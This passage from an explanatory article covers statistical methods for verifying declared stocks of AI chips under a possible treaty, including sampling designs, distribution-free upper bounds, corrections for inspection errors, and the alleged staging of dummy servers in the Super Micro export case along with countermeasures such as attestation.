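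Satellite images are less precise. Scher and colleagues say that satellites and aircraft can detect major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure. Overhead surveillance could show that a declared data center was never built, or perhaps that its cooling equipment is idle, but not how many chips are in the racks.

Live video would come closer to an inspection. In the walkthroughs that Avellar and Grunewald describe, an auditor directs an employee with a camera around the building and can ask to see randomly chosen serial numbers. If auditors did this at all 130 unvisited sites and asked for 30 chips at each, they would have about a 96% chance of noticing a 10% loss at any given site, provided the video was genuine. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake video. (A later section covers checks that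 give the wrong answer.)

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, nuclear inspectors regularly check the declared accounts of nuclear material and also keep declared facilities under surveillance. Cameras or seals at every data center could make it hard to remove thousands of chips between visits without leaving a trace. But someone would first have to visit each site to confirm that the chips were there when the cameras or seals went in.

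### Shavit's calculation

The best-known sampling calculation for AI chips, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), assumes that inspectors draw chips individually. The paper proposes a way to catch forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model it was training, and inspectors would check a random sample of a company's or country's chips for these logs. They would also check serial numbers to see whether the owner still had each chip.

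Suppose that an owner has C chips in total and uses k of them for the forbidden run. If a chip used in the run has a chance w of holding a snapshot, each check has a chance wk ÷ C of finding one. Shavit treats the checks as separate tosses of a weighted coin, so s checks all fail with a chance of

(1 − wk/C)ˢ.

This is the same formula as for a clean sample of chips drawn individually. It doesn't depend on where the chips are. Shavit suggests sending an inspector to a site if it holds several of the sampled chips, and otherwise shipping the chips to a neutral place.

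Shavit applied this to a hypothetical future world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is more than five times the number of chips in the 2022 stock. A training run of about 10²⁵ operations, then a projection for future models, would need about 1,270 of these chips for 30 days. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used would hold at least one snapshot from the run by the time it finished. Inspectors would need to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year, for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its completion. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

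These numbers would be very different if inspectors sampled by site. Suppose 1,270 chips are missing from one medium site in the example country. If inspectors drew 6,000 chips individually from the national list, they would find at least one of the missing chips more than 99.9% of the time. With the two-stage sample, they would find at least one only 20% of the time.

The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random auditing "would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion". This is a safe claim if auditors draw thousands of chips individually from a complete register, but not if they draw 20 sites.

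## Limits that hold at any sample size when some chips are missing

A safe upper limit is easiest to prove if inspectors choose sites in independent draws, as with the last section's 20 draws with replacement, in proportion to declared chips. Suppose inspectors check a fresh random batch of 300 chips on each draw and find 2% missing on one draw, 1% on two others, and none on the other 17. The estimate is again 2,000 missing chips, but the lowest 95% limit among the methods below is about 141,000, barely above the 139,000 that the same design gives after a sample with no missing chips.

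### Twenty numbers between 0 and 1

Let Z be the fraction of the batch found missing on one draw. As the last section showed, the first chip checked on each draw has a chance T ÷ N of being missing, where N is the national total of declared chips. The same is true of every other chip in the batch, so Z, which lies between 0 and 1, has mean T ÷ N, the national missing share. The 20 values of Z are independent because the computer starts afresh on each draw. Inspectors can therefore use any method that gives a valid limit for the mean of a bounded variable.

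Such a method requires no assumptions about how the missing chips are clustered. If 0.2% of the chips are missing at every site, Z is always close to 0.002. If two small sites are empty and nothing else is missing, Z is 1 on 0.2% of draws and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.002 in both cases, and a limit that is valid for every distribution of values between 0 and 1 covers both, as well as any other pattern of missing chips.

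The sample size is now 20, not 6,000. Checking more chips per visit brings Z closer to the site's true shortfall fraction but adds no observations. If a site comes up twice, inspectors must check a fresh batch, because reusing the first result would make the two numbers dependent unless they had counted every chip. Owners also must not be able to move chips from visited sites to unvisited ones between draws.

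### The Stringer bound

Financial auditors have long worked with data like these. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, defines an account's "taint" as its error divided by its recorded value. If auditors sample accounts with probability proportional to recorded value, recorded dollars correspond to declared chips and taints to shortfall fractions. The auditor computes an upper bound on the total error and compares it with the largest tolerable error.

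Kenneth Stringer proposed a bound of this kind in 1963. Let Pₖ be the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit if k of the 20 draws had found everything missing and the others nothing. These limits are P₀ = 0.1391, P₁ = 0.2161, P₂ = 0.2826 and P₃ = 0.3437. List the observed fractions from largest to smallest, z₁, z₂ and so on. The bound is

P₀ + z₁(P₁ − P₀) + z₂(P₂ − P₁) + z₃(P₃ − P₂) + …

Each draw with missing chips raises the limit by a fraction of what a completely empty site would have added. For the example, this gives

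0.1391 + 0.02 × 0.0770 + 0.01 × 0.0665 + 0.01 × 0.0611 = 0.1419,

or about 142,000 chips.

Auditors mostly complain that the Stringer bound is too high, but their experience does not prove that it achieves its stated confidence level. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) report in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* that the bound fails for some distributions at confidence levels below 50%, and that its coverage at the higher levels auditors use was unknown. They also describe a proven bound, published in 1977 by Fienberg and colleagues, but the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of possible values.

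### Gaffke's bound

Norbert Gaffke proposed a test in 2005 that leads to a slightly lower limit. Inspectors would compute the limit as follows:

1. Take the 20 observed fractions and add a 21st value of 1, the worst possible result.
2. Drop 20 points at random on a line of length 1, cutting it into 21 pieces, and use the lengths of the pieces as weights for the 21 values.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the values.
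4. Repeat this with new random weights many times. The 95th percentile of the averages is the upper limit.

The added 1 represents losses that may not have appeared in the sample. After a clean sample, the weighted average equals the length of the piece assigned to the 1, and the 95th percentile of that length is 0.139. If every observation is 0 or 1, the limit equals the Clopper-Pearson limit.

No simulation is necessary here. For any share y that is at least as large as every observed fraction, the chance that the weighted average exceeds y is

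(1 − y)²⁰ ÷ [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − z₂₀)].

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

limit = 1 − [0.05 × (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − z₂₀)]^(1/20).

The product is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9605, so the limit is 0.1408, or about 141,000 chips. For small fractions and many draws, the limit is roughly the average observed fraction plus the rule of three's 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of draws. With 20 draws, 3 ÷ n is much larger than the observed fraction, so the limit hardly depends on whether inspectors estimate 0 or 2,000 missing chips.

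Gaffke's and Stringer's bounds both take weighted averages over the positions of the random points on the line, using the same weights. Stringer's bound is the weighted average of the positions' 95th percentiles, and Gaffke's is the 95th percentile of the positions' weighted average. In the example, Gaffke's bound is lower. If that were true of every sample, a proof that Gaffke's bound is valid would also prove that Stringer's is.

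Gaffke's bound had no general proof for two decades. The statistics notes *The Gaffke Conjecture* report that extensive simulations had found no case where it failed, but the proofs covered only simple cases, such as data with two possible values. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Their theorem covers independent nonnegative variables with means of at most 1, even if their distributions differ. To test the claim that at least a share m of the country's chips is missing, inspectors would divide the fraction present on each draw, 1 − Z, by 1 − m. If the claim is true, these ratios have a mean of at most 1, so Gaffke's test rejects the claim at most 5% of the time, for any number of draws.

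In *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal interval as the sample grows, so the guarantee eventually adds almost no width. They also proved that the underlying test is "inadmissible" for two or more observations, meaning that another valid test is never weaker and sometimes stronger. This has little practical importance so far, because with more than two draws their improvement matters only if all but at most two of the observed fractions exactly equal the share being tested, and they don't claim that it yields a generally useful tighter interval. In *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) showed that no valid bound can improve on Gaffke's if it ranks the possible samples in the same order.

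Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared two-sided 95% intervals for observations of 0, ½ or 1, using exact calculations for 3,321 different distributions. With 30 observations, the results for some of the methods were:

| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
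| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.251 |
| Wald | 31.4% | 0.237 |

Abraham attributes the 94.6% to numerical approximations. Gaffke's interval was the narrowest of those that achieve their nominal coverage, and Abraham's free software computes it in under a millisecond. The Wald and Student intervals were only 6% to 12% narrower, and for some distributions they missed the true mean more than two-thirds of the time.

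### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's bound, from 1963, is much simpler. With n independent observations between 0 and 1, the 95% upper limit is

average + √(ln(20) ÷ 2n).

For 20 draws, the square root is 0.274, so the limit is 276,000 chips, nearly twice Gaffke's. The margin is the same whether the observed fractions are all close to zero or scattered between 0 and 1, because the formula uses only their possible range. The margin also shrinks slowly as the number of draws grows. After a clean sample, Hoeffding's limit would need 14,979 draws to fall to 1% of the national list, while Gaffke's needs 299, by the last section's formula.

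Two refinements don't lower the limit here. Maurer and Pontil's bound, which Phan and colleagues describe, replaces the range with the observed variance, but it adds a term that shrinks as n grows and is still 0.45 at 20 draws, so the limit is about 458,000. Anderson's bound, in the version that Abraham tested, moves 27.4% of the probability from the lowest observed values up to 1. Those values are all zero here, so the limit is again 276,000. Anderson's bound would be lower than Hoeffding's if most draws had found some chips missing.

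### Betting against a claimed share

Hoeffding's and Gaffke's bounds require inspectors to fix the number of draws in advance. Betting methods give limits that stay valid no matter how inspectors decide when to stop.

Suppose an inspector starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least a share m of the country's chips is missing. On each draw, a bookmaker pays (1 − Z) ÷ (1 − m) dollars for every dollar staked. This payout averages $1 if exactly m is missing and less if more is missing, so the inspector can't expect to gain if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the inspector's fortune ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, the inspector rejects the claim. The 95% limit is the smallest share rejected this way.

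For example, if the claim is that 200,000 chips (20%) are missing, each dollar bet returns 1 ÷ 0.8 = $1.25 when a draw finds nothing missing. An inspector who starts with $1 and bets everything on each draw has $18.19 after 13 clean draws and $22.74 after 14, so the 14th rules out the claim.

Staking everything on all 20 draws of the earlier example gives a limit of 141,000, the same as Gaffke's. The limits match because, as Ming and colleagues show, the two tests agree whenever every observed fraction is at or below the share being tested. Otherwise, Gaffke's test is at least as strong as a test that uses the best constant stake, even one chosen after seeing the draws.

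The danger of staking everything is an empty site. It pays nothing, so the inspector is bankrupt and can never again reject any claim. An inspector who stakes only half each time keeps the other half when that happens, but gains more slowly from clean draws. Another valid strategy is to split the first dollar, staking everything from one 50-cent fund and half from the other. The table gives the 95% limits for 20 draws:

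| Method | Nothing missing | 2%, 1% and 1% missing on three draws | One site empty, the rest clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 139,000 | 141,000 | 216,000 |
| Stringer | 139,000 | 142,000 | 216,000 |
| Betting everything | 139,000 | 141,000 | no limit |
| Betting half | 244,000 | 246,000 | 300,000 |
| Split between the two | 161,000 | 163,000 | 342,000 |
| Hoeffding | 274,000 | 276,000 | 324,000 |

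Inspectors have to choose each stake before seeing the result of the draw, but they can base it on earlier results. Smaller stakes are sensible if they expect to find empty sites.

### Stopping rules

Inspectors will often want to stop once the limit is low enough and carry on otherwise, but doing so breaks the guarantee of Gaffke's bound. Suppose that a fifth of the country's chips are missing, all from emptied sites, and that inspectors recalculate the 95% limit after every draw and stop as soon as it falls below 200,000. They could stop after 14 clean draws, after 22 draws with one empty site, or after 30 with two. The chance that they stop with a false limit is 7.0% within 22 draws and 8.6% within 30, and it keeps growing if they continue. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) notes that the proof of Gaffke's conjecture is not an optional-stopping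 argument, the kind that would allow inspectors to stop in this way.

A betting limit avoids this problem because Ville's inequality covers every moment at which inspectors might stop. Its successive limits form a confidence sequence. Inspectors can also keep the lowest limit reached so far, since a rejected claim stays rejected. If they stake everything and want a limit below 100,000, they need 29 clean draws. With the three small shortfalls in the example, the total is still 29, so nine more clean draws would be enough.

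An older solution is to plan the stages in advance and divide the permitted error among them. *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* (Stark 2008) describes an election audit of this kind. Officials recount a random sample of precincts and enlarge it if the errors they find leave the result in doubt, until they have recounted every precinct if necessary. The chance of wrongly confirming a result stays below a set level across all stages. Chip inspectors might calculate a limit after 20 draws and again after 40, allowing a 2.5% error each time. A clean first stage would then give a limit of about 168,000, compared with 139,000 for the all-in bet. But Gaffke's bound would still give a useful limit at each stage if inspectors found an empty site, while the all-in bet would not.

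### Drawing sites without replacement

Inspectors who draw sites with replacement waste some visits on repeats. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends betting to audits that never pick the same item twice. The audits estimate what fraction of a company's total recorded value is misstated.

The auditor draws each transaction from those that remain, usually in proportion to recorded value. If π is a transaction's share of the total value, f its misstated fraction and q its chance of selection on that draw, the auditor records f × π ÷ q. The average of this number over the possible draws is the misstated value in the unaudited transactions, as a share of the total value. To test a claimed total misstated share m, the auditor subtracts the share already found from m and bets on whether the next number will be above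 or below the remainder. The auditor can change the chances of selection between draws, as long as they are set before each draw.

The auditor can also use arithmetic to set limits on the total misstatement. It can't be less than the misstatements already found, or more than those misstatements plus the full value of the unaudited transactions. These limits are certain, and they help most when a few transactions account for most of the value.

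Shekhar and colleagues ran simulations in which auditors stopped once the interval was at most 5 percentage points wide. Drawing transactions with probability proportional to their value required considerably fewer audits than drawing them with equal probability. When auditors drew with equal probability and used no arithmetic limits, they almost always had to check every transaction.

For the example country, drawing without replacement would typically lower the limit from 139,000 to about 100,000 if inspectors bet everything and found nothing missing at 20 different sites, though the exact figure depends on which sites are drawn. But the method assumes that each audit reveals the exact misstated fraction. Checking 300 chips gives only an estimate, and inspectors who treated it as exact would subtract the wrong amount before the next bet. They would have to add a margin for the error or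 count every chip at each visited site, which is a lot of work when several sites hold 50,000 chips each.

The method can also use predictions of where the errors are. Ideally, auditors would draw each transaction with a probability proportional to the amount misstated, because every draw would then give exactly the right total. They don't know those amounts, but an AI system might predict them. If auditors know how accurate the predictions are, they can use them to set each transaction's chance of selection. If they don't, they can use the predictions only to adjust each observation by an amount that averages out to zero. The interval then stays valid even if the predictions are useless, and in the simulations the savings grew as the predictions improved. Inspectors could try the same with predictions of missing chips based on each site's electricity use.

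In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a set of 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya. They wanted to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. Their method, which uses predictions both to choose the next label to check and to correct the estimate, needed a median of 603 checks. An earlier confidence sequence needed 4,021, and a version of Hoeffding's bound for sampling without replacement needed 4,154. They also tested the methods of Shekhar and colleagues on four datasets. On one, the version with corrections needed fewer checks at the median than their own method, but reached the target precision within the budget in only three-quarters of runs.

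These savings would be smaller for chip inspectors. Lin and colleagues draw labels one at a time, and each label takes about the same effort to check wherever it comes from. Inspectors who drew chips that way would spend most of their time traveling. The target of 2 percentage points is also loose for inspectors, since 2 percentage points of a million chips is 20,000 chips.

### Size classes and sites that inspectors always visit

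The example country's original design visits all ten large sites and draws the others by size class. Its 20 observed fractions don't have the same mean, because a visit to a medium site estimates the missing share among medium sites only. According to Bissias and Learned-Miller, Gaffke's lower bound applies to the largest mean when the means differ. Inspectors apply the bound to the fractions of chips present, so they would get an upper limit on the missing share in the class where that share is smallest, which can't serve as a national limit.

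Treating the large sites separately is better. Inspectors could visit each large site once and make ten independent draws from the other 140 sites, with probability proportional to size. The only uncertainty about the large sites then comes from sampling chips within them, and the bounded-mean limit applies to the 500,000 chips at the other sites. The two limits need a combined error of 5%, most of which should be allocated to the smaller sites because the uncertainty is greatest there.

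Suppose the 1% shortfall from the example is at a large site, and that the draws from the smaller sites include one with 2% missing and one with 1%. Allowing a 4.5% error for the smaller sites, Gaffke's limit there is

500,000 × (1 − [0.045 × 0.98 × 0.99]^(1/10)),

or about 134,400. At the large sites, 3 of 3,000 checked chips are missing, and a Clopper-Pearson limit with a 0.5% error is about 1,800. The national limit is therefore about 136,000. That is slightly lower than the 141,000 from 20 draws with replacement, and inspectors are sure to see every large site.

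Hoeffding's bound can handle the original design directly. *CleanScore* (2026), which is about auditing AI benchmarks, gives a version for samples drawn without replacement from several classes. Adapted to fractions between 0 and 1 and a one-sided limit, the margin is

√(ln(20) ÷ 2 × the sum of W² ÷ n over the classes),

where W is a class's share of the national list and n is the number of sites visited. The medium sites contribute 0.4² ÷ 8 = 0.02 to the sum and the small ones 0.1² ÷ 2 = 0.005. Each large site counts as a class of its own with 300 checked chips, and all ten together contribute less than 0.0001. The margin is about 194,000 chips, and adding the estimate of 2,000 gives a limit of 196,000. (Auditors often have populations in several parts too, and Bentkus, Kalosha and van Zuijlen (2004), in *Confidence bounds for the mean in nonparametric multisample problems*, develop bounds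 for that case.)

Inspectors can get a tighter upper limit from the original design by extending the worst-case reasoning for clean samples. Stark takes the largest error in the audited precincts, after adjusting for factors such as precinct size. He then considers every way of spreading enough errors to change the election result, and finds the one most likely to produce a sample with no error larger than the one observed. For chips, suppose that inspectors count every chip at the 20 sites and the largest shortfall is 2%. In the worst case, nine medium sites and 30 small ones are empty, as before, and every other site in the country is missing 2% of its chips. The limit is 120,000 + 0.02 × 880,000, or about 138,000 chips. With only 300 checks per site, it would be somewhat higher, because a site that appears to be missing 2% could be missing more.

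Like staking everything, this method gives no limit if inspectors find one empty site, because the largest shortfall is then 100% and every arrangement of missing chips is consistent with that. Inspectors who think they might find an empty site should plan to use Gaffke's bound for the smaller sites, or Hoeffding's if they have already drawn their sample by size class.

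## When a check at the rack gives the wrong answer

The calculations so far assume that inspectors correctly record whether each chip they check is there, but they can make two kinds of error. They can record a chip as unaccounted for when a full investigation would have cleared it (a false alarm), which pushes the estimate up and can cause needless accusations. They can also record a missing chip as present (a missed diversion), which pushes the estimate down and can make the upper limit too low.

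### False alarms

If 0.2% of checks on chips that are present wrongly report them missing, inspectors can expect about 12 false alarms in 6,000 checks. Even if no chips were missing nationwide, these false alarms would be enough to produce the entire estimate of 2,000 missing chips.

A rate of 0.2% would not be surprising. Clerks mistype serial numbers, technicians replace boards without updating the list, and paperwork for chips out for repair gets lost. At the supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45% of its chips per year, a little over five months of unrecorded replacements would produce that rate.

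At that rate, the chance of getting through 6,000 checks without an alarm is about six in a million. The limits for clean samples are therefore useful only if inspectors follow up every alarm and clear the false ones. ASTM says almost all uses of its zero-defect standard require a false-alarm rate known to be zero.

Following up 12 alarms is manageable, but most of the evidence comes from the owner. Inspectors who readily accept repair records will have fewer false alarms but miss more diversions, since a smuggler can forge a repair record. If they are in doubt, they can leave the chip on the missing list. This will make the upper limit too high, which is safer than making it too low.

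### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they use the Rogan-Gladen correction, which requires two numbers. The sensitivity, Se, is the chance that inspectors record a missing chip as missing. The specificity, Sp, is the chance that they record a present chip as present, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp.

If p is the true missing share, the share that inspectors record as missing is, on average,

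q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term covers missing chips that they catch, and the second covers false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails if Se equals 1 − Sp, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, inspectors are as likely to report a chip as missing when it is present as when it is gone, so their reports carry no information about whether it is missing.

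The table shows what happens to the estimate of 2,000 missing chips under different error rates:

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,220 | 2,860 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,430 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When few chips are missing, a small false-alarm rate matters more than a large loss of sensitivity. At false-alarm rates above 0.2%, the corrected estimate would be negative, and inspectors would report zero.

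The correction also makes the estimate less precise. If inspectors know both error rates exactly, they divide the standard error by Se + Sp − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the standard error rises from about 1,080 to 1,200, even though the estimate falls to 1,110.

Usually they have to estimate the error rates too, by trying out their procedure on chips whose status they already know. Suppose they try it on m₁ chips known to be missing and m₀ known to be present. If V is the variance of q, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

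[V + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)².

The middle term is negligible here because p² is tiny, but the last term can be large. If inspectors tried the procedure on 2,000 chips known to be present and got two false alarms, the standard error would rise to about 1,430 chips, more than the estimate itself. Reducing the uncertainty from the false-alarm rate to 100 chips would take about 100,000 such trials, which is far more work than investigating the 12 actual alarms.

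### The correction in a weighted sample

Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, extend the correction to weighted surveys. They replace q with a weighted average of the shares recorded in each class. The example country's inspectors record 0.1% of checked chips as missing at large sites, 0.25% at medium sites and 0.5% at small ones. The weighted average is

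0.5 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.2%,

which is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate divided by a million.

This version uses the same two error rates for every class. If small sites keep worse records, inspectors should measure a false-alarm rate for each class and correct each class's estimate before adding the estimates together.

Rogan and Gladen proposed a normal approximation for the confidence interval, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes it as known to perform poorly. Bayer and colleagues instead simulate the uncertainty in all three inputs. They repeatedly draw a recorded share, a false-alarm rate and a sensitivity from the distributions used for exact binomial limits or their weighted equivalents. They put each set of three into the formula and take the 95th percentile of the results as the upper limit.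 In the example, with two false alarms in 2,000 trials, a known sensitivity of 90% and the earlier effective sample size of 1,720, the limit is about 4,500 missing chips, compared with an uncorrected Korn-Graubard limit of 4,860.

In simulations with 100 people tested, 60 known cases and 300 known non-cases, Bayer and colleagues found that their intervals had roughly the stated coverage or better. An older method by Lang and Reiczigel set the lower end too high more often than theirs did, and set the upper end too low about as often.

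All of this assumes that the chips used in the trials resemble the chips in the inspection. That is plausible for false alarms, because inspectors can run trials at ordinary data centers where they have already accounted for every chip. It is much less plausible for missed diversions, because inspectors can hide some chips and see whether their colleagues notice, but they don't know how good a smuggler's fakes will be.

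### The staged inspections in the Super Micro case

A US criminal case gives some idea of how far smugglers might go. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for its own use, and secretly sent many of them on to China.

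The indictment alleges that the group deceived Super Micro's own compliance team with thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas. The group allegedly set these up for an audit in August 2025, in warehouses where the real servers were supposed to be. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. If each was supposed to hold eight chips, as is common, that would be about 17,000 chips, well above CNAS's 10,000-chip threshold.

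Some of the deception allegedly involved the auditors themselves. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor at an earlier audit. During the August 2025 audit, a compliance worker was allegedly away being entertained at the customer's expense. Sun allegedly said the staging would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators and a shuttle bus.

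In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect the customer's purchases. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Sun and a broker reused some of the dummies, and that surveillance cameras recorded their preparations. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and dummies. Gerut reports that Sun allegedly posed as "Michael", an employee of the customer's law firm, when answering the officer's questions.

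Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. The details of the staging come from the indictment and remain allegations.

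### When a whole site passes

If inspectors had drawn 300 serial numbers at a warehouse like this and read only the stickers, they might have found all 300. Drawing 3,000 wouldn't have helped, because every check would have had the same flaw.

Errors that affect chips separately are much less dangerous. Suppose each missing chip has a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others. An empty site would still have practically no chance of passing 300 checks. The limit after 20 clean draws comes from empty sites, so it would stay at 139,000 missing chips.

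Now suppose that staging works for the whole site at once, so that an emptied site passes 30% of the time. If a share m of the country's chips is missing, all from emptied sites, each draw has a chance m of landing on one of those sites and a chance 0.7m of exposing it. The chance of 20 clean draws is (1 − 0.7m)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

m = (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) ÷ 0.7 = 0.199,

or about 199,000 chips. ASTM gives the same formula for individual items that inspectors sometimes misclassify. Other pass rates give these limits:

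| Chance that an emptied site passes | Upper limit after 20 clean draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 139,000 |
| 10% | 155,000 |
| 30% | 199,000 |
| 50% | 278,000 |
| 75% | 556,000 |
| 87% or more | no limit |

With a 30% pass rate, inspectors would need 30 clean draws instead of 20 to get back to a limit of 139,000.

The example country's original design has the same problem. If an emptied site passes inspection 30% of the time, the limit after a clean sample rises from 120,000 to about 176,000 chips, with 13 medium sites and 46 small ones emptied in the worst case. At higher pass rates, a clean sample no longer rules out emptied large sites, even though inspectors visit all ten. With a 75% pass rate, all ten could be empty, leaving half the country's chips missing, and there would still be about a 5.6% chance that every one passed.

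Nobody knows the true pass rate. ASTM allows for misclassification only when its rate is well understood and constant, which is not the case if smugglers keep improving their fakes. Inspectors could run exercises in which a friendly team stages a site and another team tries to catch it. If the second team caught all ten fakes in ten exercises, inspectors could say with 97.5% confidence that the pass rate was below 31%. Combining this with a 97.5% limit from the 20 draws gives a limit of about 244,000 missing chips at 95% confidence overall. This limit holds only if the friendly team is as good at staging as the smugglers.

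Inspectors can also correct the estimate for staging by dividing it by 0.7, the chance that they see through it. This makes the estimate right on average if every loss is an emptied site, but it doesn't help much because the estimate still varies widely from draw to draw. Suppose one medium site has lost all its 10,000 chips. Inspectors visit it in 20% of draws and see through the staging in 70% of those, so they estimate about 71,000 missing chips in 14% of draws and none in the other 86%.

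### Chips that arrive after the notice

An owner who learns which sites inspectors have picked may not need replicas, because the owner can fill the gaps with real chips from other sites. The proof that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased assumes that the draw doesn't affect which chips are missing, so it fails here. If owners react to the draw, the estimator gives, on average, the number of chips that would be missing if their site were visited, which could be zero no matter how many are really gone.

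Suppose inspectors read only the stickers, and the owner can move and relabel chips before the inspectors arrive. The 20 selected sites are supposed to hold 582,000 chips. As long as the country still has that many, the owner can fill all 20 sites, and every sample will be clean. The other 418,000 chips could be missing, and no calculation based on the sample would show it.

The problem is worse when inspectors visit the sites one after another, because the owner can reuse the same chips. In principle, the owner could fill each site in turn with the same 50,000 chips while 950,000 were missing. Moving 50,000 chips between sites would take many workers and be hard to hide, so the realistic danger is a smaller shortfall that the owner can cover overnight. If owners filled the gaps at half the sites where chips were missing, the estimate would be about half the true total on average, and the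 standard error would not reflect this bias.

The same thing can happen inside a site. At ten minutes per chip, 300 checks take 50 hours of work, so a small team will be there for several days. If inspectors hand over the whole list of serial numbers on the first morning, the owner has several nights to relabel chips. They should instead reveal the numbers in small batches, just before checking each batch.

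### Checks that make the sample trustworthy again

Reading stickers is a weak test, and stronger ones guard against different tricks:

| Check | What it exposes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Powering up the equipment | Non-working replicas | Working chips with the wrong labels |
| Reading the device's own identity | Relabeled chips | The right chips, brought back for the visit |
| Visiting all selected sites at once | Chips shuttled between selected sites | Chips brought in from unselected sites |
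| Arriving before chips can travel | Chips brought in from elsewhere | Chips stored close by |

The most useful addition is probably cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a unique key built into it. A sticker on another chip can't reproduce this proof. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming each chip's identity by attestation. They also recommend checking labels for tampering and checking the credentials of the owner's representatives against a list submitted in advance, a precaution that might have exposed "Michael".

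Inspectors don't need to run the thorough test on all 300 chips. As with missing chips, 29 random tests at a site give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake if 10% of the chips are fake. If the whole site is staged, one test is enough. Running 29 tests at each of the 20 sites takes 580 tests, which should include chips that have already passed the sticker check. If inspectors retested only the chips that failed it, they would correct false alarms but not find the diversions it missed.

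Attestation needs power, so it doesn't work on servers that are still boxed. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly in storage. Inspectors could unpack a random selection and run them on a test bench. A chip they can't start should count as unaccounted for until someone shows that it is real but broken.

Visiting 20 sites at the same hour takes 20 teams, and the owner could still borrow chips from the other 130 sites. Inspectors could ask for a halt to all movements between sites from the moment the owner gets notice, and check delivery records for recent arrivals. They could also have chips at unvisited sites send their IDs over the network during the visits. An owner who had moved a chip to a selected site couldn't also have it respond from its listed site.

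Timing a chip's answer is one way to check where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A reply within two milliseconds can't have come from more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. They estimate that a network of these servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia is developing a version of the system. But the method works only for chips that are installed and connected. Smugglers could also delay replies to obscure a chip's location, use fast private cables to make it seem closer, or take over one of the servers.

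Video walkthroughs could cover the unvisited sites more cheaply, if auditors can tell a live feed from a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors control the encrypted stream themselves and make unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code. For fixed cameras, they suggest placing each one in view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so a forger would have to fool several systems at once.

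None of these tests helps if the inspector is part of the scheme. A colluding inspector who covers five sites can pass all five. Inspectorates should therefore assign inspectors to sites at random and at the last moment, and send a second team to recheck a few sites without telling the first.

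## Missing chips that no declared list contains

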